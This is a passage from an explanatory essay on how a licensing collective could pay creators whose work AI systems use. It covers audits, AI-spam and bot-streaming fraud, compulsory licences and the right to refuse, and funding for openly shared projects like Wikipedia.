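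A collective also has to check what its licensees owe. The same organisation later sued Spotify for reclassifying its subscriptions as bundles that include audiobooks, which reduced the revenue counted as music, according to Fortune (2025). Small publishers could not afford such a lawsuit alone. If 10% of the ILC's income pays for audits and lawyers, the expense may be worthwhile.

### Volume, quality and refusal

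Paying by use encourages people to produce whatever the system counts. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a man with collecting more than $10 million in music royalties by making songs with AI and having bots play them. A website owner could try something similar by publishing thousands of AI-written pages, hoping that answer engines will cite some of them. Any money paid for those pages would come out of other members' shares.

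A collective can exclude obvious fraud, but a mediocre site with thousands of genuine pages is harder to deal with. Canada's collective avoids counting pages by dividing most of Google's money according to how much journalists work. This rewards an outlet for employing a court reporter, whose salary is the main cost of her stories, whether or not she is good at the job. It wouldn't help an encyclopedia or a photographer.

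Compulsory licences raise a different objection, that owners can no longer refuse to license their work. Owners whose work nobody else has lose the most. India's proposal concerns training, so the only newspaper at a court hearing could still keep its current stories behind a paywall. But once a developer had lawful access to them, the newspaper could not hold out for a higher price for their use in training.

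The model of 20 creators showed that the right to refuse is worth little money to a small owner with ordinary material, so a guaranteed payment could easily be worth more. But some people refuse for reasons other than money. A novelist may not want a model to imitate her at any price, and under a compulsory licence she would receive a royalty for something she opposed.

### Openly shared knowledge

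Payment systems generally require owners to restrict access, whereas projects such as Wikipedia give anyone permission to copy. Stricter rules could therefore lead people to put work they once shared behind a paywall. Data Leverage Newsletter also notes that open material from one group can weaken another group's bargaining position. A developer that can use a free encyclopedia, for example, will pay less for a commercial one.

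*The RSL 1.0 Standard*, RSL Collective's evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry, explains that the standard lets a website set different terms for commercial companies, schools and non-profit groups, and allow ordinary search while refusing AI summaries. Sites that share their work freely can ask AI companies for a contribution, according to RSL Collective (2025). Such a request has less force than a set price, but it lets a volunteer project seek money without closing its pages to readers.

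Data Leverage Newsletter goes further, proposing that lawmakers define some material as free to train on by default. It suggests that non-profit groups or universities might get clearer permission to use large public collections of web pages. This would spare researchers who earn nothing from their models a compulsory fee, as a royalty on revenue already does to some extent.

The newsletter also calls for public funding for shared knowledge, alongside agreements like those Wikipedia has made with large AI companies. For a volunteer project, how the money is spent may matter more than how it is divided among volunteers. Funding servers, software and tools for editors can help people contribute without putting a price on each edit. Paying royalties to individual volunteers could attract people who write for the money, and editors would then have to spend more time removing their work.
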